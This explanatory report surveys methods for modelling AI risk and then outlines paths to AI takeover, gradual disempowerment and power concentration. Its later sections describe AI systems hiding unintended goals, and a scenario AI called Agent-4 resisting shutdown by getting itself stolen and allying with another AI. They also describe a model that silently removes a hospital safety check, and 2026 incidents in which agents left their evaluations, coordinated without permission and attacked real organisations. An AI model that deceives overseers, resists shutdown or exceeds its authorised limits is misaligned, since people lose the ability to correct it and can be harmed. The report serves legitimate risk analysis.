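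Other deletions rest on assumptions about how the world works. The team removed scenarios in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research, arguing that AI would not become a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. But governments can also race because they wrongly believe a decisive technology is close. For similar reasons, in futures without automated research, the team paid less attention to unsolved alignment, where developers have not found a way to make AI systems share their goals. Less capable systems with the wrong goals could still do great harm if people put enough of them in charge.

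Which futures are deleted can depend heavily on definitions. For example, unless there is an international agreement, the team also ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. Read literally, however, both are met if a Chinese developer is two years ahead, so the rule deletes that future too.

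The Centre for Future Generations made its most consequential choice before any pruning, when it left decisive strategic advantage out of its nine parameters. It defined this advantage as AI being able to undermine nuclear deterrence, and treated it as a result of other parameters because superintelligent AI would probably bring it about. Leaving it out avoids counting the same thing twice, but two futures with the same values for all nine parameters could then differ in whether one party can disarm everyone else. In a study of the worst outcomes, that difference is too important to be decided only when the scenarios are written as stories.

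The storytelling did bring some of it back. In one ending, AI systems try to consolidate their power. In another, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. These endings appear because the writers thought of them. The 512 combinations did not guarantee them, so it helps to have imaginative writers.

### Working backwards from a harm

Safety engineers often start with a disaster and ask what would have to go wrong first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

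A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top and its causes below, joined by AND where all of them are necessary and by OR where any one is enough. For example, the top event might be that a small group seizes lasting control of a country. In a much simplified tree, this requires three things. AI systems must be able to run an army and a government. The group must command those systems, because it developed them, stole them or holds public office. Soldiers must fail to stop the group, either because machines have replaced them or because they go along with it.

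There is one way to meet the first requirement, three ways to meet the second and two ways to meet the third, which makes six routes to the event. Engineers call these routes minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the event. They show where a safeguard would help most. Perfect security against theft blocks two of the six routes, while keeping human soldiers who would refuse such orders blocks all six. The table of 66 combinations doesn't show this, because it lists who ends up with power but not how they got it.

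An event tree runs the other way. It begins with an event, such as the theft of a model, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the knot of the bow-tie is the moment when people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The left side shows possible causes, including rapid self-improvement and a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, with barriers such as limits on computing power. The right side runs from the agent acquiring resources to global catastrophe, with barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown.

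Touzet and colleagues use "risk modelling" to mean combining such a causal path with estimates of likelihood and harm. They complain that most published estimates for AI only measure what a model can do. A model's score at finding software flaws is only one input, because the risk also depends on how many criminals would use the model, what they would attack and how well the defences would hold. Since there is little historical data, modellers have to ask experts for ranges and then run thousands of simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

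The estimates are very sensitive to how the steps depend on each other. Suppose each of the three requirements in the invented coup has a 10 per cent chance of being met. If they are independent, the probability of meeting all three is 0.1 per cent. But a group that already has such capable systems would find the other requirements easier to meet. If meeting the first raises the chance of each of the others to 50 per cent, the probability of meeting all three is 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times as high, even though the overall chance of each requirement is still 10 per cent.

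Jackson and colleagues point out a deeper problem, which better numbers would not solve. The classical methods assume engineers can name the possible failures in advance. That works for a reactor, which has known parts and a known purpose, but it works badly for general-purpose AI, which people use in many settings and which can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. Even this survey of the field covers only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and parts of the loss-of-control problem, so a coup like the one above falls largely outside it.

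Fault trees also need a top event, and some bad futures don't have one. If people lose influence over thirty years, there may be no day on which a safeguard failed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis suits such cases better. It describes a system as controllers that give orders and receive feedback, then looks for unsafe orders, including ones given while every part is working normally. It could describe a ministry whose officials approve whatever their AI advisers recommend because they no longer receive information that would reveal a mistake.

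Another option is to map causes without arranging them in a strict tree. Clarke and colleagues linked 26 parameters, directly or through each other, to the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The map represents a strategy as a change to one of the parameters. Convergence Analysis likes this feature but considers the method fragile, because it is useful only if a great many causal links are right.

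### The single detailed narrative

A writer can also skip the combinations and describe one future from beginning to end. Daniel Kokotajlo did this in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which follows AI year by year, and the later *AI 2027* takes a similar form. The writer starts from the present, decides what the main parties would do next, and bases each year on the events of the year before. Critics then look for steps that don't follow from earlier ones.

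Writing a scenario as a story forces the writer to explain things that a table leaves blank. In one ending of the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, a fictional company, OmniAI, releases a powerful open-weight model in 2027. It withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds protection against malicious retraining. Volunteers soon write their own version of the software. In December a research group breaks the protection, and a wave of automated hacking follows that nobody can stop by recalling the model. In the table of nine parameters, all of this is a "yes" for open-weight models and a "no" for guardrails. The story also suggests what to watch, since withholding the software fails almost at once, while the protection against retraining holds for a while.

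A single detailed story covers only one path, and its detail makes that path unlikely. Readers also can't tell which details matter. OmniAI's decision may have determined the outcome, or perhaps another company would have released a similar model a month later. The Centre for Future Generations partly addresses this by giving each scenario two endings. In Plateau, the ending depends on whether one huge training run succeeds.

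Detailed stories also go out of date quickly. In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026, but the task lengths METR measured were still rising steeply that spring. This counts against the story's dates more than against the idea that progress could stall later. Dated stories can at least be checked against events, which is hard to do with a scenario defined as a corner of a grid.

Writing a narrative is also a good way to test a combination from a table. One of the 19 bad futures in the worked example has several blocs, a lead of only months, obedient systems, and a permanent disregard for the weak. It is not obvious how the disregard could be permanent when the lead is so short. A writer telling this story year by year would have to find the event that made it permanent, and would have some reason to doubt the combination if they could not find a believable one.

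## How can a search find failures that nobody has thought of?

A table can only combine parameters that somebody has thought of. Kilian and colleagues could generate 15 million combinations from the 14 parameters they chose, but none of them would include a danger that depended on a fifteenth.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that not having thought of a failure is a deeper problem than not knowing its probability. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize fault trees, which work only if engineers can name the failures in advance. People also tend to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event they remember, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

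A computer can check far more combinations of known causes than a person can, and people can surprise each other in ways none of them would have planned. Still, no method can produce a complete list of dangers.

### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, uses a computer to search many futures for the ones where a plan fails. Analysts need a model that can calculate how the plan would do under any given set of assumptions. They run the model thousands of times with different assumptions and store the results.

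The analysts then decide what counts as failure, such as a cost above some limit or a result far short of what another plan would have achieved. Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, described a method called scenario discovery for making sense of the failures. An algorithm looks for a simple region of the assumptions that contains most of the failures, for example "more than four developers, and less than six months between the first and the second". One common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims off whichever thin slice most raises the share of failures in what remains. The final region is the scenario, and it goes on the list because the plan does badly there, whether or not anyone had worried about it beforehand.

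Two numbers measure how well a region describes the failures. Density is the share of runs in the region that fail, and coverage is the share of all failures that lie in the region. Suppose 120 of 1,000 runs fail, and the algorithm finds a region of 100 runs that contains 84 of the failures. The density is 84 per cent, and the coverage is 84 out of 120, or 70 per cent. A larger region would usually have more coverage and less density. A region containing all 1,000 runs has full coverage, but its density is only 12 per cent and it doesn't help identify when the plan fails. The algorithm could improve both numbers by adding a dozen conditions, but then hardly anyone could understand the result or plan for it.

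Analysts normally spread the runs evenly over the possible assumptions, including unlikely ones, so the 12 per cent is not the probability that the plan will fail. They bring in probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the dangerous region would have to be for another plan to be better. If that threshold is 10 per cent, two people who put the region's probability at 20 and 60 per cent can still agree to switch plans.

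The 36 failures outside the region may matter more than the 84 inside it for finding the worst outcomes. The algorithm looks for failures that have something simple in common, and a rare, extreme failure may have little in common with the rest. Labeling each run a success or a failure also gives a plan that barely misses its target the same label as one that ends in extinction. Analysts can address both problems by searching the remaining failures separately and by repeating the search with a stricter definition of failure.

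### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of an AI race small enough to work through by hand. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

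Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability, so one can easily overtake the others by cutting safety. When μ is large, the most capable team tends to win anyway.

The model assumes that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. If one team cuts its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of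 disaster of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

When μ and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Each team is less likely to win when there are more teams, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster.

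Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

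Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

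The number of teams can also have a surprising effect. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. This happens because only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. A planner who assumed that openness is safe and that more competitors are dangerous would have missed both results.

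Scenario discovery works on this model too. Suppose a government plans to let five teams race, none of which knows any capabilities, and counts any run with a disaster probability above 50 per cent as a failure. If 1,000 runs cover enmities from 0 to 1 and values of μ from 0 to 5 evenly, about 250 of them fail. Three of the regions an analyst might choose are:

| Region | Runs | Failures | Density | Coverage |
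|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity above 0.5, μ below 1.25 | 125 | 125 | 100% | 50% |
| Enmity above 0.4, μ below 1.5 | 180 | 170 | 94% | 68% |
| Enmity above 0.2, μ below 2 | 320 | 230 | 72% | 92% |

On a chart of enmity against μ, the failures form a triangle, so any rectangle that contains all of them also contains cases that aren't failures. The result is that hostile teams are dangerous when cutting corners gives them an advantage, which is unsurprising. The method is more useful for models with dozens of parameters, which nobody can chart.

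The model's omissions reveal more than what it includes. Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements they didn't make, such as letting teams hate some rivals more than others, or making teams unsure how safe their own precautions are. They also exclude enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The model includes neither governments nor theft.

For the study of power gaps, the model's most serious omission is how the winner uses its AI. Any AI that works as intended counts as a success, even if the team that built it uses it to rule everyone else. When all capabilities are public, the races with the widest leads are the safest in the model, because a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution. Someone who relied on this model alone would welcome one team pulling far ahead. Running it a million times wouldn't correct that impression,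 because no run includes what the winner does next. The modeller would have to add a parameter for the winner's behaviour, and would only do so after thinking of the danger.

### Games

Human players can raise dangers that an exercise's designers left out. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitated tabletop exercise about an AI race, some players represent the United States and China, and others represent developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

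Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years saw some patterns recur. Races made the imagined world less stable. Players often reached international agreements that were then hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs similar exercises. It held about 25 while preparing that scenario, and more than 100 people commented on the text. A session can take six hours or more, and a game master decides the results of the players' moves.

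Other groups have adapted the format. *AGI animals wargame*, an account by the organisation Sentient Futures, describes a version about animal welfare held in Warsaw. The organisers ran the original exercise once to learn how it worked, then wrote a new starting scenario and revised it after a trial. They gave players roles that matched their expertise, including governments, AI developers, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and journalists. The players negotiated in character for three hours, over four rounds. In a game with no meat producers or animal advocates, harm to animals would probably never have come up. The choice of roles therefore affects which dangers come up, as the choice of parameters does in a table, and either choice can leave a danger out.

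A game can be very useful if a player makes a move that defeats a plan the planners thought was sound. One such move is enough, because the planners can then check whether the weakness is real. They can also add the move to a computer model as a new parameter and search for the conditions in which it would work.

The players' choices are much weaker evidence of what real governments and companies would do. People who sign up for such games are often already worried about AI, and they lose nothing if their country loses. The starting scenario also strongly influences their choices. One session of the AI Futures exercise assumed a US administration that was more capable and more worried about AI than the players expected in reality, and that led an international agreement to pause. An agreement in that game is little evidence of how likely a real one is. After another session, a player thought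 China could have pushed much harder for an early deal, and wanted to replay the game to see whether China could win that way. Players have also complained that the game master has to decide quickly what their more creative moves lead to.

There are also too few sessions to support statistics. If AI systems seized power in 5 of 25 games, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 39 per cent, even if the games were independent random samples. That rate would also apply only to similar players under the same rules. A pattern that appears in nearly every session might come from the rules, and the facilitators who report it are usually the ones who apply those rules.

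### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues want institutions to routinely invent disasters and have other people estimate how likely and how costly each one would be. They model this on an exercise that the US Treasury already sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. The 2024 version describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury gives the amount of explosive, the direction of the wind and the districts under the cloud, and asks insurers what they would lose on property, interrupted business and injured workers.

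Dark speculation divides events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, labeled *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Events move between these groups in only one direction, because people can imagine something they had never thought of, and something they imagined can later happen. The method is meant to move as many events as possible out of the unimagined group before they happen.

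An agency, which might be a government body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. It sends the story to a community of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. They estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and they also track real disasters. The agency combines their figures with those for real events, publishes the story and the new total, and starts another.

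The story has to include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway, where 5,000 people ride in the contaminated carriages. A story like this makes it easier to plan a response. A government could arrange for certain requests to an AI system to trigger checks on laboratories and a warning to passengers.

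Carpenter and colleagues represent losses over time as the sum of a steady trend, small random fluctuations and sudden jumps, which are the catastrophes. Each type of catastrophe occurs at a rate λ and has an average size ξ, so its expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If underwriters thought the subway attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, its expected loss would be $200 million a year. That average doesn't show most of the danger, because a typical year has no attack. If every such attack cost exactly $40 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss would be about $2.8 billion, 14 times the average.

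An analyst who doesn't speculate will still think of some imaginary disasters by chance. If this analyst notices a share π of the imagined risk, the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. In the example, an analyst who notices a quarter of the imagined risk underestimates it by $150 million a year.

The mathematics doesn't show that speculation makes estimates more accurate, though. It measures the other analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate, so the speculators' estimate counts as more accurate by definition. The model allows underwriters to misjudge losses, but it assumes that these errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues admit that nothing checks the estimates against reality when the event hasn't happened, and they report no trial of the whole procedure. The Treasury exercise is a precedent for only half of the procedure, because insurers mainly estimate how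 much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how often such bombs will go off, which is harder to estimate.

The formulas are also unclear about how to combine several stories about the same kind of attack, adding them up in one place and averaging them in another. Ten subway stories worth $200 million a year each come to $2 billion if they describe separate dangers, but $200 million if they are ten guesses about the same danger. If the agency added them up, the danger that attracted the most writers would look the largest.

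### Why the storytellers should not set the odds

Carpenter and colleagues have underwriters estimate the probability of scenarios that other people wrote, because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe believable is badly placed to decide that it is nearly impossible. This separation matters most for "red line events," whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI because of them. A single exaggerated estimate could push the total over that line, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

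Separation helps only if the underwriters are calmer or better informed than the writers. If both groups are equally frightened, such a system could do worse than an analyst who had never heard the story. Two separate teams can also make the same mistakes if they come from the same profession and read the same books. Carpenter and colleagues warn that writers tend to invent events that are especially dramatic or resemble ones they already know, and suggest using varied teams of writers.

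Even two perfectly independent teams would miss some of the worst outcomes of power gaps, because the method deliberately ignores slow change. If people lost their influence over thirty years without any sudden jump, there would be no catastrophe for the underwriters to price. The model also assumes that the same kind of event can happen repeatedly, at a rate that doesn't depend on past events. In reality, one attack often leads to others, and human extinction or a permanent dictatorship could happen only once. Underwriters could give extinction a finite price, but it is hard to see how their experience with car bombs would help them choose it. If they called the loss infinite, that one story would outweigh every other consideration, which Carpenter and colleagues regard as naive.

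Publishing the stories could also give terrorists ideas. An AI system with goals of its own could read them, learn what its overseers were watching for, and choose a different plan. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories secret from such systems, but that would make it harder for people to share what they had imagined and check each other's estimates.

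## What could happen if AI systems gained power over humanity?

Humanity could lose control to AI systems suddenly or gradually. In an AI takeover, the systems gain control of humanity's future against human wishes. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over work and decisions to them for reasons that seem sensible at the time, and end up with little influence over their own lives. Both happen in several steps, some of which would be much easier to stop than others.

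### How a takeover could happen

A takeover begins with AI systems that have goals their developers did not intend. Developers can't write goals into a system directly, so they reward behaviour that looks right during training, but very different goals can produce the same behaviour. In *AI 2027*, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional company, can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things they can check. Better ways of inspecting a model's internal workings could stop a takeover at this stage, before anyone depends on the model.

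Next, people give such systems important work because their competitors are doing the same. A company with doubts about its best model can withdraw it, but may then fall behind. An agreement to slow down would ease this pressure. In July, Axios's *First look* (2026) reported on a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would stretch advances that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), but neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how fast anyone develops AI.

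At the third step, people can no longer correct the systems. A system might have copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, or be running services that people can't do without. It might be designing its successors and giving them its goals, as OpenBrain's model Agent-4 does. Before this point, people can still stop the process if they notice the problem, can switch the system off, and are willing to accept what they would lose by doing so.

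*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on what OpenBrain does after its researchers find evidence against Agent-4. In the "Race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4. Its successors spread through the government and the army, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "Slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, and a small committee ends up in control of them.

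The last step, extinction or permanent subordination, could happen because people obstruct the systems' goals or might try to take back control, even if the systems don't hate them. By then, only the systems' own goals, or some reason for them to bargain, would protect people. This sequence assumes that AI systems can turn their intelligence into power, which is uncertain.

Readers disagree about how realistic the endings are. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, praises the scenario but argues that only the Race ending is realistic, because the other relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be.

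### How AI 2027 has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project checked the first year of its scenario against actual events. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the project had predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the best model got 74.5 per cent. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

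*AI 2027* describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would move the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors combine the results. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average by category. Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the trajectory their model implied or the one they published, which contained an error.

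None of this tests whether a takeover would follow. The 2025 part of the scenario is mostly about companies selling better AI agents, and a story in which people stay in control could begin the same way. One of the wrong predictions matters for the later steps. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project found that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. A closer race puts more pressure on companies to take risks, but also means a dangerous system would probably face rivals of similar ability.

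### Superhuman AIs that compete for control

A follow-up scenario, written with the AI Futures Project's team at the start of 2026, explores that possibility. It differs from the original mainly in assuming that three American companies are within a month of each other and that Agent-4 resists being shut down.

An AI with an unintended goal can cause harm without plotting to. In an early accident in the scenario, one company's model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital and removes a safety check to make it run faster. Four patients die. The model had detected the danger but did not report it, because its training had rewarded speed.

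Agent-4 is more dangerous because it plans ahead. It expects its developer to shut it down, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy and forms an alliance with China's leading model. The American president orders the shutdown too late. Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. Some put it in charge of weapons.

Even so, the two allied systems estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they bargain with Elara-3, an American system that does serve its developers. The two systems get three-quarters of outer space, and the United States and its allies get the rest. Elara-3 keeps people safe on Earth. The three systems design a fourth AI to enforce the deal, and most governments never learn what they have agreed to.

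In this scenario, competition pushes companies to release unsafe models, but it also limits the danger by producing a trustworthy system strong enough to bargain with the others. The scenario is weak evidence that real AI systems would make peace. The writer considers it just as possible that the deal collapses into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. The deal also requires shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power for several months, which governments might refuse to do.

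### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

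At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency covered the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026).

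These incidents are evidence that, to complete a task, AI systems sometimes go far beyond what people have authorised, and that hundreds of them can work together without being told to. The incidents are not evidence of a bid for control, but this is only partly reassuring, because a takeover could also start with a narrow goal if the system came to treat human interference as an obstacle.

People were able to correct the systems, but not immediately. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI then acted to contain them, and later paused some training for two weeks. Agents that were trying to avoid discovery might have had longer to act before being discovered.

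Later tests suggest that the problem persists. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). Two models are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). So a developer under heavy competitive pressure can still hold a model back.

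### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did the job people gave it. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. If AI did the work instead, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions would have less reason to respond to those choices.

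The process starts when AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work, including making decisions. Companies that insist on human approval lose business to those that don't, and states worry about falling behind others. Governments could stop the process here by requiring people to make certain decisions, or by taxing AI revenue to pay for human work. But the more profit such rules cost companies, the harder they will try to get around them, and a country that adopts the rules alone may fall behind the others.

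In the next step, people lose the income and bargaining power that came from being needed. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages disappeared, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to people being unable to afford to survive. According to the paper, much of the effort to prevent this would have to come after AI was already in use, for example by making sure people's needs were still met.

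States would need their citizens less too. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year in tax, $70 billion of it from wages. If a tenth of its workers strike for a year, it loses about 7 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose that after automation it collects $200 billion, only $5 billion of it from wages. It would lose just 0.25 per cent of its revenue in the same strike. Automating the police and army would also remove the officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

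Until now, an ideology that destroyed the people who believed in it usually died out with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers. People might also spend so much time with AI companions and advisers that the AIs shaped most of their beliefs.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if one of these systems fails people, its connections to the others can spread the damage, even though people might hope the others would make up for it. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for weaker rules and advertise the benefits of automation. If it succeeds, it grows richer and can lobby harder.

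Even a sensible remedy can create a new weakness. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. A government might also protect people from manipulative AI by regulating what they see and hear, but those powers would let it hide its own failures. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help only if AI-generated propaganda didn't determine how they voted.

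In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes a shell game in which people rely on some other system to solve the problem. People who work on the economy expect the state to redistribute wealth, while people who study the state expect democratic culture to keep the state accountable. Each answer may be reasonable by itself, but all of these systems would become less dependent on people at the same time.

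Despite this argument, some remedies might still work. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, for instance, would depend less on annual payments from the government. Courts would still have to protect their ownership, but they already do that.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The people running the leading states and companies could ask honest AI advisers what was happening and agree to stop it. The critic therefore expects power to end up with a few people, unless AI systems have goals their developers didn't intend.

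Kulveit replied in the comments that someone can own something or have formal authority over it without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who now has almost no say in how the government spends them. Likewise, AI systems in a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution, while the minister approves decisions without really making them.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. That history looks more like a takeover, after which later rulers surrendered power because they had learned from it. It supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title does not guarantee power, but it also suggests that rulers notice when they are losing power and fight back.

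The critic also tried to construct the strongest version of the argument, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop offering honest ones because they make the companies look bad. Nobody hears a clear warning, and people gradually accept that AI systems should use most of the world's resources for their own purposes. The critic found this more convincing than expected, though still unlikely.

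Another objection is that a slow problem gives people time to respond, and future AI could help them. Kulveit answers that by then, weaker AI systems would already have changed the companies and governments that decide what the more advanced systems are for. If so, the best time to act would be before the problem is obvious.

A commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that modern economies also support many people who don't work. Pensioners and people with severe disabilities have kept their rights even though employers don't need them. But they have relatives who work, and pensioners can vote in elections that still matter. Their example is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone was needed.

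Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that what such scenarios mainly lack is resistance. Their feedback always makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could cause mass protests or new laws long before the technology could replace everyone.

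This criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and give reasons why they might fail. Expectations can also speed the process up. If students believe that AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, which will give firms more reason to automate. Resistance doesn't always succeed either, and a frightened government might respond to unrest by automating its police sooner.

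### Who ends up with power, and can people get it back?

| Outcome | Who has power | What happens to people | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with extinction | AI systems | Nearly everyone dies | No |
| Takeover with subordination | AI systems | They live on terms set by the systems | Only if the systems fail or allow it |
| Bargain between rival AIs | AI systems, alongside a US-led world government | They keep the Earth but lose most of space | Not while the AI that enforces the deal still works |
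| Relative disempowerment | Largely automated companies and states, with people nominally in charge | They may live well but decide little | Yes at first, with growing difficulty |
| Absolute disempowerment | Automated companies and states that no longer need people | They struggle to get necessities and may die out | Probably not |

The last two rows use Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while their share of influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI companies bought up land and energy until people could no longer afford food and heating. It would then be permanent because people would have no money, work or force left to change it with.

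In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that gradual disempowerment would still threaten a world that had survived faster dangers such as a takeover. He says he knows of no good solution. A society that had already let AI run its army and power stations would also be easier to take over.

If AI systems gained power gradually, there would be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. Wages alone could be misleading, because in a simplified model in the paper they rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. People might therefore feel most secure shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

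## What could happen if a few people or one state gained power over everyone else?

If AI systems do what their owners want, a few people could keep control and use it against everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, even company directors and ministers may end up with little real control. Earlier rulers could never hold that much power alone, because they needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to collect taxes and pass on orders, and workers to produce what the state needed, and any of these groups could refuse.

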